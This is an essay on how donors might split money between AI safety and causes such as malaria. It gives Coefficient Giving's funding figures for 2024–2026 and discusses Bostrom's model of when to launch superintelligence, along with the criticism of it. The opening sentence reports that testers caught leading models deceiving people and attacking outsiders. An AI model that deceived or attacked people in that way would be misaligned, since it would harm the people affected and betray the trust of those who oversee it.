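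In 2010 the danger from advanced AI was theoretical, but by 2026 testers had caught leading models deceiving people and attacking outsiders. A donor no longer has to rely on a stranger's story to believe that advanced AI could be dangerous, though it is still hard to show that a particular grant reduces the danger.

### When to divide effort

A donor who cares only about the total good done does not have an investor's reason to diversify. Investors spread their savings because they would suffer if one company failed, but a charity's failure would be no worse for the people it serves if the donor had given to nothing else. If AI work does slightly more good per dollar on average, such a donor with $10,000 should give it all to AI work, because a gift of that size is too small to change how much good each dollar does.

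A whole society has to divide its effort among causes. Suppose that doubling the money for a cause always does the same amount of good, and that doubling spending on AI safety does three times as much good as doubling spending on malaria. The best division is then three dollars for AI safety to every dollar for malaria. If all the money went to AI safety, even the cheapest bed nets would go unbought.

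In this example, where a small donor should give depends on where everyone else gives. The next dollar should go to AI safety if the world divides its money equally between AI safety and malaria, but to malaria if AI safety already gets 90%. Two donors with the same values could therefore be right to make opposite choices in different years.

Some donors still have good reasons to divide their money. Thousands of people who follow the same adviser act like one very large donor, so the adviser has to consider diminishing returns. A person may also feel torn between duties to people alive now and to future generations, and want to honour both.

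Work is harder to divide than money. A malaria researcher who spent half of each week on AI safety would probably do neither job well. An excellent nurse may also do far more good in a clinic than as a mediocre AI safety programmer, even if AI safety is the more important field. It therefore makes sense for people with different talents to specialise in different problems.

### How funders divided their money in 2025 and 2026

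Coefficient Giving, which grew partly out of GiveWell, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety and has also been the largest single donor to the programmes GiveWell recommends. Its own figures, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and GiveWell's accounts give this picture:

| Coefficient Giving's support | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
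| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Programmes GiveWell recommends | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion promised |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

The even split in 2026 was not the original plan; GiveWell had expected a little over 10% of Coefficient's giving for the year. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) reports that Coefficient then added $825 million to the $175 million it had promised in December, and called the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Coefficient expects other donors to bring much more money in the next few years, so it wants to fill gaps now and prepare projects that can use that money later.

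Funding from other sources is also growing quickly. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million. It forecasts another $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to the field in 2025. The forecast total of about $1.8 billion would still be less than half of what the world spent on malaria in 2024.

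None of this is an argument for relying on a single AI. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and that it spreads its funding across work that seems useful in many possible futures. The money pays for alignment and control research, policy work and training people, mostly at separate organisations.

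Coefficient tries to make the last dollar do about the same good in each of its funds, as a large donor facing diminishing returns should. But Berger thinks this can distract from creating new organisations. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme in AI safety. MATS had five fellows in its first intake and now runs several intakes a year of around 100 people each. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. If Coefficient had relied on comparing last dollars in 2019, it would probably have missed this opportunity. But Coefficient picked this example after it had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often such grants succeed.

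### Whether to build sooner or later

In 2003 Bostrom advised people to build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible. He reasoned that somebody would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to face its dangers at some point, and that a good superintelligence could then protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons. If superintelligence and nanotechnology each carried a 10% risk of extinction, developing nanotechnology first would expose humanity to both risks, for a total of 19%. Developing superintelligence first might keep the total at 10%.

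In another paper from that year, which he summarises in the new one, Bostrom showed that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they lowered the risk of extinction. If humanity could last a billion years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would be worth as much as ten million years. "With great care" therefore matters much more than "as soon as possible" to anyone who counts future generations.

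The 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die each day, so if the AI would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 62 million more. To save as many lives, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive now have an average of about 40 years left. If a successful AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%. Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable, and most people would refuse a gamble that would probably kill them and their children.

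He then asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make the AI safer. His basic formula gives these results for an AI that starts with a 50% risk of killing everyone:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, people need not wait long.

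The formula overstates how many people would die during a delay. It assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so that people live an average of 40 more years. That would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. With a starting risk of 20% and research that cuts it by 10% a year, the recommended delay under the formula is eight months. Using the actual death rate raises it to about 11 years, or slightly less because today's population would age.

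Counting future generations makes the best delay even longer. Suppose the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% chance each year that something else wipes out humanity. With the same starting risk and the same research, the best delay is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is about 1%.

Bostrom acknowledged when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had left out this wider view. One reader feared that people would quote the paper as general support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complex view and would not endorse that part alone. This did not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

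Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than one might expect from the 97%. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to test, so he would move quickly until then and pause before releasing it widely, often for a few months or years. He prefers that the leading company use its own lead for this pause, though he notes that such leads last only a few months. A government ban might push the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. A ban before the system is finished might also exhaust the public's patience before the pause that matters most.

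MIRI and the AI Futures writers want to stop sooner, partly because they doubt that a company in a race would pause at the right moment. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures writers expect, people on both sides may soon recommend the same thing. Either approach would require tests that people trust and a way to make every developer wait, and donors can fund work on both now.

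Short timelines also change which projects deserve money. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) recommended work whose benefits would compound. For example, if every researcher trains two more every two years, one researcher becomes 243 in a decade. That was good advice in 2010, but a training programme that starts today may produce its first experts too late. People who can already test models or secure data centres are more valuable if only two years are left than if the forecasts are wrong and there are twenty.

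Bed nets would still be worth buying even if a friendly AI were about to arrive. A child saved by a net this year might live for centuries if Bostrom is right about what a good superintelligence could do.
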